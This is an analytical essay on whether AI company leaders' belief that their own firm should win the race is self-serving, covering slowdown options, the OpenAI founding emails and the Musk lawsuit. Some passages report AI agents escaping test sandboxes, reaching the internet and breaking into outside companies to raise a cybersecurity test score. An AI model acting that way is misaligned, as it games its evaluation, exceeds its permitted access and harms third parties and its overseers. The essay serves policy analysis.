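# Self-Serving Beliefs Among AI Leaders and Their Willingness to Slow Down

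## The companies, the belief and what slowing down would mean

A small number of companies train the world's most capable AI models. Several of the people who run these companies, and many who work for them, think more powerful models could do catastrophic harm, up to killing everyone, yet they are competing to build them. A common explanation is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so the world is better off if the most careful company builds it first. Leaders who give this explanation usually mean their own company. It matters to everyone whether they are right, and whether money, status and rivalry helped persuade them, because this belief can make a leader unwilling to slow down when slowing down would be wise.

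Some people inside the industry share the fear. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) presents his estimate alongside the company's warnings to investors. Nobody has a tested method for calculating such odds, but they matter here as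 reports of what the builders believe. Those beliefs make their conduct puzzling because, as Umoh put it in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, these leaders fear the race they are trying to win.

### The companies and what they are building

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since 2026. Meta also trains large models, and Chinese developers are close behind the American companies, often with models that anyone can download.

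The beliefs of a few people at these companies can matter more than they would in an ordinary business. Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public, and it describes its control structure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before its first public share sale. The seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance the interests of shareholders against those of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Ordinary shareholders will have little power to force the founders to speed up or slow down.

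The companies' stated goal has long been artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it instead as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leaders and the head of the chip maker Nvidia were openly talking of AGI as having arrived, Axios reported. The argument about safety has moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people. One reason for the urgency is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human guidance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive dates the start of this process across the industry to roughly the summer of 2026.

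Three dangers come up most often. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims nobody gave it and people can no longer stop it. Misuse means people use AI to do great harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Concentration of power means whoever controls the strongest AI, whether a government or a company, gains power over everyone else that no election, court or competitor can check.

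A small case of the first danger occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* treats the episode as one of the shocks that led insiders to favour a slowdown. The damage was slight, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same faults would do far more.

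A company that succeeds in leading AI could itself bring about a dangerous concentration of power. Amodei acknowledged this in a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say so.

### Three claims inside one belief

The belief at issue is that humanity will be better off if the leader's own company succeeds than if a rival succeeds or development slows. Success can mean building superintelligence first, or staying at the front while several companies build it. Believing only that the company's success is better for its shareholders would be an ordinary business judgement.

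Put that way, the belief runs together three claims that need separate support:

1. We are better than our rivals. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it had better be us.
2. Our winning would be good in itself. The world with our superintelligence in it would be a good one, whoever else might have built it.
3. Our winning is the best available outcome, a slowdown included.

Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her company builds superintelligence first, 20% if a rival does, and 5% if all the companies take two more years to build it. She can hold the first claim, because 10% is less than 20%. She may also hold the second, if she thinks a 90% chance of cured diseases and great wealth is worth a 10% chance of catastrophe. Her figures don't support the third unless she also thinks that waiting two more years for those benefits is worse than an extra five percentage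 points of risk.

Each claim is harder to support than the one before. The first requires a comparison between companies. The second requires a judgement that the leader's own safety methods are good enough, which a leader could get wrong while being right about every rival. The third requires a further premise, that slowing down would not reduce the danger, would delay the benefits too long, or cannot be achieved by anyone. The third claim also implies the first, as long as a rival's victory is one of the available outcomes. It does not imply the second, because the best available option can still be terrible.

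The three claims also justify different conduct. A leader who holds only the first has a reason to oppose any slowdown that gives the lead to someone worse, but no reason to oppose one that slows everyone equally. The second gives her a reason to build superintelligence at some point, but not necessarily soon. Only the third gives her a reason to refuse every slowdown. Much confusion comes from treating an argument that establishes the first claim as if it also established the third.

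Whether a leader sees their own victory as the best available outcome depends on which outcomes they think are possible. If they are convinced that no slowdown will ever happen, then being better than their rivals is nearly enough to make their victory the best outcome left. So a disagreement that sounds moral is often about whether a slowdown is feasible, which depends partly on what the companies themselves do.

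In public, the heads of the two companies that have spoken most about slowing down do not go as far as the third claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei says Anthropic exists because a careful company working in the industry can make AI less dangerous for everyone than it would otherwise be. That is closest to the first claim, although it compares a world with Anthropic to one without it and does not address Anthropic winning. He goes on to call stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", which comes near the third claim. Yet in his September essay he had written that an extra year or two, if the companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. His position is therefore that his company leading is better than a full halt but not better than a slower race among everyone. Constantin (2026),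 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They could not have written that sincerely if they held the third claim without conditions.

A leader's statements, beliefs and actions may not match. A self-serving belief, meaning one a person holds partly because it benefits them, can still be true.

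### The kinds of slowdown and what each costs

Slowing down can mean limiting how fast capabilities grow while development continues. In 2026 the usual word for this became "pacing". Amodei defines it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Kanchwala reported in September, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that Altman has also said pacing does not mean stopping.

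A company that slows down may lose ground to rivals, and it must still pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, and that failure to meet one obligation could trigger defaults on others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

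Those are large numbers, but lawyers write the risk section of a share filing to list everything that could go wrong, not to forecast what will happen. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion of money on hand. He notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, during what he calls a rough patch for the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. He thought that growth disappointing. It suggests that a company can survive falling behind for a few months, but it is little evidence that one could survive a lag of two years.

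In a unilateral slowdown, one company slows down while its rivals carry on, so it alone risks losing customers, researchers and investors. Amodei argues that a careful company has more power to pull others towards good practice when it leads, so slowing down may also reduce its influence. The gain in safety may be small too. Anthropic backed a coordinated slowdown in a report earlier in 2026 and, according to Fudan University's summary, said that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less.

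Companies sometimes slow down alone. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The delay of at least six weeks is mainly meant to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators. The delay goes somewhat further than he expected, but six weeks is a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a great difference.

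A company can instead promise to slow down only if a danger sign appears. It gives up almost nothing when it makes this promise. The sacrifice comes later, when the sign appears and rivals have seen nothing that obliges them to stop. The people who must then decide whether the sign is serious enough are also the ones who will lose by stopping. OpenAI has acted on such signs. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was running. Altman and Brockman later described a pause in September, also after an escape, which they said came "at a real competitive cost".

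Companies can also slow down together. The best-known design ties a joint pause to a danger sign. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer whose model fails must pause certain work and tell the other developers, who then pause related work too. They all study the capability, put safeguards in place and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The order of the race stays roughly the same, so each company loses less ground than it would by pausing alone.

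Each company accepts other disadvantages in exchange. It may have to stop because of a fault in another company's model. The leading company gives up the chance to widen its lead. All of them must let outsiders see enough to detect cheating, and must trust that developers outside the agreement will not catch up in the meantime. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are also legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. By October, Altman was explaining to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

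If a legislature imposes the slowdown, no company under its jurisdiction can opt out. That protects a company that means to comply from others that would undercut it. But the company no longer decides when the danger is great enough to justify slowing down or when the slowdown ends. How much else it loses depends on the law. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would scale back a research programme. The prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, called for in 2025 would stop development until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the call by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

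Companies have often resisted rules much milder than a slowdown, which suggests that they highly value their freedom to make their own decisions. The New York legislator Alex Bores, for example, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

An agreement between states would have the widest reach. It answers the objection that American restraint would give China the lead, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the agreement held, a company would lose no ground to rivals in the countries that joined. The company would still owe its minimum payments, and revenue from better models would arrive later. It would also have the least say over the terms, and the agreement would work only if governments could verify each other's compliance. Many of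 the people building AI nonetheless say they want this kind of slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter urging Washington to back an international framework for pacing AI, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### How things stand in December 2026

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now publicly call for pacing, while both companies continue to build. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in model training on November 30. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Altman and Brockman proposed the same day that all frontier companies accept limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts their competitive position. The proposal, in OpenAI's post *People must remain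 in control of the future*, does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. In the same post, Altman and Brockman wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic has told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

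## What AI leaders have said about why they should build it

Leaders of frontier AI companies have explained their reasons in interviews and essays, and in emails, text messages and a diary that a lawsuit made public. Private messages aren't always candid, because a founder writing to a possible donor is also trying to raise money. But the founder isn't trying to reassure regulators or customers, so differences between a leader's private and public statements deserve attention.

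### OpenAI's founding emails

Most of the private record concerns OpenAI, because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers messages released through the case and in OpenAI's blog posts. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory working towards AGI, in 2014.

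Altman claimed only that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it, and he gave no reason. He dismissed the possibility of stopping the work in one sentence and did not ask whether anyone could slow it down, which would be easier. Anyone who thinks their own victory is the best available outcome needs to answer that question too. In the same email he promised that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation".

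Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman publicly wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by opponents of the AI race, quotes the line against him.

A month after his first email, Altman sent Musk a plan for a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This comes close to the second claim, that the project's success would be good in itself, because it assumes that these five would judge the world's good well. Altman also suggested paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their reward would not depend on what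 they built. He evidently saw from the start that money could bias people's judgement, but his email contained no comparable check on the five.

When Altman drafted the public announcement that December, he left out Google and wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and not "concentrated in the hands of the few". Among themselves, the founders still saw their work as a contest between sides. On launch day Musk told the staff that other organisations outgunned them by a ridiculous margin, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

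The founders were also less committed to openness than the company's name suggested. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Brockman prepared a softer answer for a fact checker at Wired magazine, in which he acknowledged that giving research away might not always be the best approach but did not mention recruitment.

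### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Musk's objection to DeepMind was about who would hold power. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Nobody in the released emails offered evidence that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wanted that kind of power.

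By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more computing power than donations would buy, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, the chief executive's job and initial control. He said his control would "change quickly", and that on a board of sixteen he would accept about a quarter of the influence. One proposal, which the founders never adopted, would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each, according to Local News Matters.

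On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so they should not build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him.

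They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their own decisions. They had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough. Nor had they seriously considered what success would mean for the world, because the idea of succeeding had seemed so "hubristic".

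This letter deserves more weight than most of the record because the two people who wrote it were admitting something that reflected badly on them. It is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI's victory would be good regardless of what happened inside the company. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd "had enough". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Altman told Musk's associate Shivon Zilis he had lost a lot of trust in the two writers.

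OpenAI has since given its own account of these talks in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which it published while preparing to face Musk in court. The company says that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

China later joined Google as a rival to beat. In July 2017 Musk forwarded the founders an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. By July 2024 Altman was making a related case in public. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) describes a newspaper article in which he urged America to make sure that "democratic AI" prevailed over "authoritarian AI". The critics at If Anyone Builds It object that AI researchers now cite China although nobody did when OpenAI began. The 2015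 emails support this, but within two years the founders were using the argument privately to support a change of structure they were already considering. China may still have been a good reason for that change, but it can't have been the original one.

### Brockman's journal and the trial

Brockman kept private notes in 2017, and Musk's lawyers obtained them. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the passages that the judge quoted when she sent the case to trial. Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November he wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". At the trial he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (*Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back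 $29 Billion*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

Musk's side used other lines to argue that Brockman and Altman had deceived him. Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) He also wrote that taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI published longer extracts and disputed that reading. It said that Musk was demanding a commitment to the non-profit, that Brockman was explaining to himself why it would be dishonest to give one, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

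The longer extracts make Brockman look more scrupulous, though the reference to a billion dollars remains. The lines about money don't prove that he didn't care about the mission, since a person can want to get rich and also want to keep AGI out of one man's hands. In 2017, either wish would have given him reason to refuse Musk's terms and find another way to raise capital. His diary therefore can't settle which one moved him, and he may not know either.

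The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

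### A plan for a coalition

An adviser once presented OpenAI's leaders with an alternative to racing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the New Yorker's April 2026 account. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then working on safety at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Under this proposal, OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with a NATO-like international body to make sure companies deployed the technology safely.

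As Hedley remembers it, Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Brockman then reportedly proposed something close to the opposite, which was that OpenAI could make money by getting rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to bid against each other for its technology. Staff called this the "countries plan", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI called the New Yorker's description of these discussions "ridiculous", while former employees stood by it.

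The episode bears on the claim that a company's own victory would be better than any other available outcome, including a slowdown. To believe that on the merits, a person has to compare winning with cooperating. If Hedley's memory is right, Brockman instead judged cooperation by whether it would help OpenAI win. But Hedley was recalling meetings from almost nine years earlier, and some of the people who took Hedley's side in OpenAI's internal quarrels, including Amodei and Clark, later founded a competitor.

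Brockman's own email to Musk about OpenAI's strategy, sent in January 2018, gives a different picture. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and OpenAI should make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". No leader has rejected the third claim more plainly in private. He also called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed what the company had to do to keep it. He thought that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That forecast, which proved wrong, would have made an OpenAI victory look good in itself. Three months later, OpenAI published a charter that promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it.

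### What the other leaders have said

Hassabis has talked more about how the last stage of AGI development should go than about who should win. A listener's notes on one interview, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, record his view that a "CERN for AI" is still the best path for the final few years of the AGI project, because it would improve safety. CERN is the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Under such a plan a joint project would win, so Hassabis was not claiming that it would be best for Google to win. The plan still gives DeepMind a reason to be in the lead, since a laboratory that had fallen behind would have little power to bring the others together.

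Hassabis also tried to bind his own company. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he got Google to pledge to keep its AI out of military and weapons use. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes AGI as his life's goal and asks whether he had compromised for a chance to reach it. The narrower lesson for an outsider is that a leader may be more careful than rival leaders but unable to make the company act the same way.

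Amodei, by contrast, at first hoped for cooperation. In a July 2017 podcast he said he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety. He asked whether other organisations could be brought to cooperate and said, "My hope is that we can." Alexander describes years of quarrelling at OpenAI between a safety faction led by Amodei and a business faction led by Brockman, which usually won. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, reasoning that a careful leading company could make the whole industry safer.

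Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI existed and before Amodei worked in technology. This is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. It has no bearing on the separate belief that Anthropic should be at the front, which nobody could hold before the company existed.

Musk's stated reasons have changed the most. In April 2016 Sam Teller, who handled messages for him, passed on a journalist's request for comment. Musk replied to Teller that it was wise to approach AI with caution and ensure that no one company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. By June 2025 he owned an AI company, and he explained the change in remarks that *If Anyone Builds It* reproduces. He said he had been "dragging my feet on AI and humanoid robotics" because he didn't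 want to make the killer robots of the *Terminator* films real. Then he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He could be a spectator or a participant, and "I'd rather be a participant". He thought the result would most likely be good, and said that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

In these remarks Musk accepted the premise of Altman's 2015 email, that AI is coming anyway, but did not conclude that a better builder should therefore get there first. He did not say that xAI would be safer than Google or OpenAI. That leaves only his preference for taking part, which is honest but gives nobody else a reason to want him to. He has made the moral case at other times, most obviously against OpenAI. In February 2023, the month before Musk started xAI, Altman told him how much his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised and added that "the fate of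 civilization is at stake".

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has never needed the argument, because he has not shared the fear that AI may be catastrophic. In remarks that a journalist sent to Musk's office in 2016, he called Musk's warnings "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient to people "unless we really mess something up". He still differs from the others about where the danger lies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, feared that concentrated control would weaken America and empower a few gatekeepers, while Amodei feared that powerful capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Only a leader who thinks AI may be catastrophic has to explain why building it is still right, because one who thinks it is mostly safe can build it for ordinary business reasons.

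### Altman on the "ring of power"

Altman has come closer than any other leader to saying that wanting to control AGI distorts people. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. The attack hurt nobody. Altman linked it to a critical profile of him that had just appeared, and responded with a personal blog post. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* and PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* both quote the post at length.

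Altman was trying to explain why there had been "so much Shakespearean drama between the companies in our field". He wrote that "once you see AGI you can't unsee it", and that the situation had "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" that drove people to "do crazy things". In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its bearer power over others and corrupts nearly everyone who handles it, including those who mean to use it well. Altman specified that the ring is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself.

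Altman said the only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring". He proposed doing this by empowering individuals and making sure the democratic system stays in control. He said OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". Two weeks later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) again presented the future as a choice between power held by a few and power spread widely.

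If the post is right, it undermines the second claim. If nobody should hold the ring, a world in which OpenAI alone controls superintelligence is bad, however good OpenAI's intentions. The post also gives a reason to distrust the first claim when a leader makes it about himself, since Altman says the thought "better me than him" distorts people's judgement. His own 2015 email, in which he wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, was about who should control it.

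Altman applied this to himself only in part. He wrote that the dynamic affects "people", without exempting himself, and he called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". But the faults he admitted, according to the two outlets, were an aversion to conflict and his handling of OpenAI's former board, and neither is a case of wanting the ring too much. He gave Musk as his example of someone pursuing control, and was proud of having resisted that pursuit.

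Others had already put the question to Altman directly, including Sutskever and Brockman in 2017. When Chris Anderson interviewed him at the TED conference in 2025, Anderson showed a picture of the ring and raised Musk's charge that it had corrupted Altman. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety* says the charge could plausibly apply to Musk as well. Altman took up the metaphor himself a year later.

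Altman's remedies would also restrict OpenAI to different degrees. Empowering individuals mostly means giving them access to AI models, and a company can do that while still deciding by itself what to train next. Democratic control would restrict OpenAI much more. The New Yorker reported that Altman had welcomed regulation in public while quietly lobbying against it, a finding that Mother Jones (2026) repeats. PC Gamer asked why an unelected leader should be a stakeholder in AI if the aim is to democratise it. A fair reply is that someone has to run the company while governments work out what to do. But it is hard to judge the post's sincerity from its words, because a man affected by the ring could write the same words and mean them. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member, told the New Yorker that Altman was no "Machiavellian villain", but could convince himself of his own shifting sales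 pitches.

### Companies founded on distrust

Several of today's AI companies were founded by people who had decided they could not trust an existing one. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not want Google to reach AGI first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic after losing a long argument over its priorities. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 after failing to win control, founded xAI while accusing OpenAI of endangering civilisation. Sutskever questioned whether Altman was fit to run OpenAI, then left and founded Safe Superintelligence. DeepMind, which is older than all of these companies, and Meta do not fit this pattern.

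The founders may have been right each time about the company they distrusted, but they responded by building another one, which gave every company one more rival to cite as its reason for hurrying. They also could not all be right about their own companies. Outsiders learn little when a founder says his company is safer than the last one, because the founders of the last one said the same.

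## The argument that it is better for us to build it than our rivals

A founder who distrusts his rivals can still be right that the world is better off if he competes with them. The full case for a careful company building powerful AI, instead of leaving it to others, has six premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Who builds it first changes how it turns out.
3. We are safer or better motivated than whoever would take our place.
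4. Our taking part does not speed up or worsen the race enough to cancel the gain.
5. We will keep our values under pressure and use a lead well.
6. Nothing else we could do would help more.

"We" here means a single company. Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, both at Anthropic, have defended most of these premises at length, Amodei in his essays and Karnofsky in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025 to advise it on the risks of advanced AI. He is married to Anthropic's president and told Wiblin that he was not a neutral party, but his reasons may still be good.

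### Whether anyone could hold AI back

Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who shares his view of the danger refused to be involved with AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would get the investment and much of the talent. He thought Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it alone dropped out.

The best-known objection comes from Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or barely pursued because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have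 mostly left human genetic modification alone without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. Grace concludes that economic forces push technology forward less strongly than people think.

AI has far more money behind it than human cloning ever had, and governments now see it as a source of military power. Also, in most of Grace's cases, a regulator, a profession or public opinion held the technology back, and a single developer stepping aside would not have been enough. Her examples are therefore weak evidence against the claim that one company can't stop AI by leaving the field, but they are evidence against the much stronger claim that nobody can slow it. A leader who concludes that AI can't be stopped because their own company can't stop it is making an unsupported inference, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk.

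Grace also suspects that people in this debate treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. Even Karnofsky's "slight" slowdown would be a delay, and Amodei thinks that one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger. The phrase "whatever we do" in the premise obscures how much delay a company's absence would cause.

The premise has also become truer because people acted on it. Wiblin pointed out that in 2019 the field consisted mainly of OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders were both worried about AGI, so restraint by one might have influenced the other. Karnofsky agreed that safety-minded people would have slowed AI more by withdrawing ten years earlier, but he still thought the effect would have been moderate and that nobody would have done much with the extra time.

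### Whether it matters who is first

Amodei rejects the view that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards the model's developer has built and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI systems may also be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

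This argument is plausible for present models, but for superintelligence it holds only if alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment is easy, a careless company will manage it too, and if nobody can manage it in time, a careful company's victory will end as badly as anyone else's. Grace makes the second point when she writes that it is futile for safety-minded designers to win if they have no way to make the system safe enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a risk that a prudent civilisation would accept.

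Wiblin also suggested to Karnofsky that if several companies build very powerful AI within months of each other, the most reckless may decide the outcome, however careful the others are. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins. He noted that police follow more rules than criminals, yet most countries keep reasonable order. If careful companies run most of the world's AI, he argued, their systems can watch for dangerous ones and counter them. He conceded that this fails if recklessness is itself an advantage, and named biological weapons as a possible case where attack beats defence. His argument relies on history, but in the same interview he described AI as potentially the second species ever able to transform the world, which makes history a weaker guide to AI than to policing.

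Being first may also matter less than people in the race assume. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is mainly about states, but its argument applies to companies too. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader may need to be far ahead of everyone else, not just the first to reach some level of AI. Staying far ahead is difficult when a rival can steal the leading model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or train a cheaper model on its answers.

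If they are right, a company that comes second by a few months hasn't lost everything, and a careful company has less reason to hurry. It may still have a good reason to take part, because it could influence how everyone else builds AI.

### Five companies that each think they are the best

Nearly every frontier company describes itself as a responsible builder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) collects their mission statements. OpenAI wants to build "safe and beneficial AGI", Anthropic wants to build systems that people can rely on, Microsoft promises AI "worthy of trust", and Google DeepMind says it is working to ensure that AI benefits everyone.

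Suppose five companies each believe they are the best builder. At most one is right, so an observer who knows nothing else about them should give each no more than a one-in-five chance. Learning how confident they are barely changes this. Suppose the best builder would certainly believe in itself, while each of the others had only an even chance of doing so. An observer who heard from just one confident company should raise that company's chance of being the best from 20% to 33%. If the observer then learns that all five are equally confident, each company's chance returns to 20% because the evidence for each is the same.

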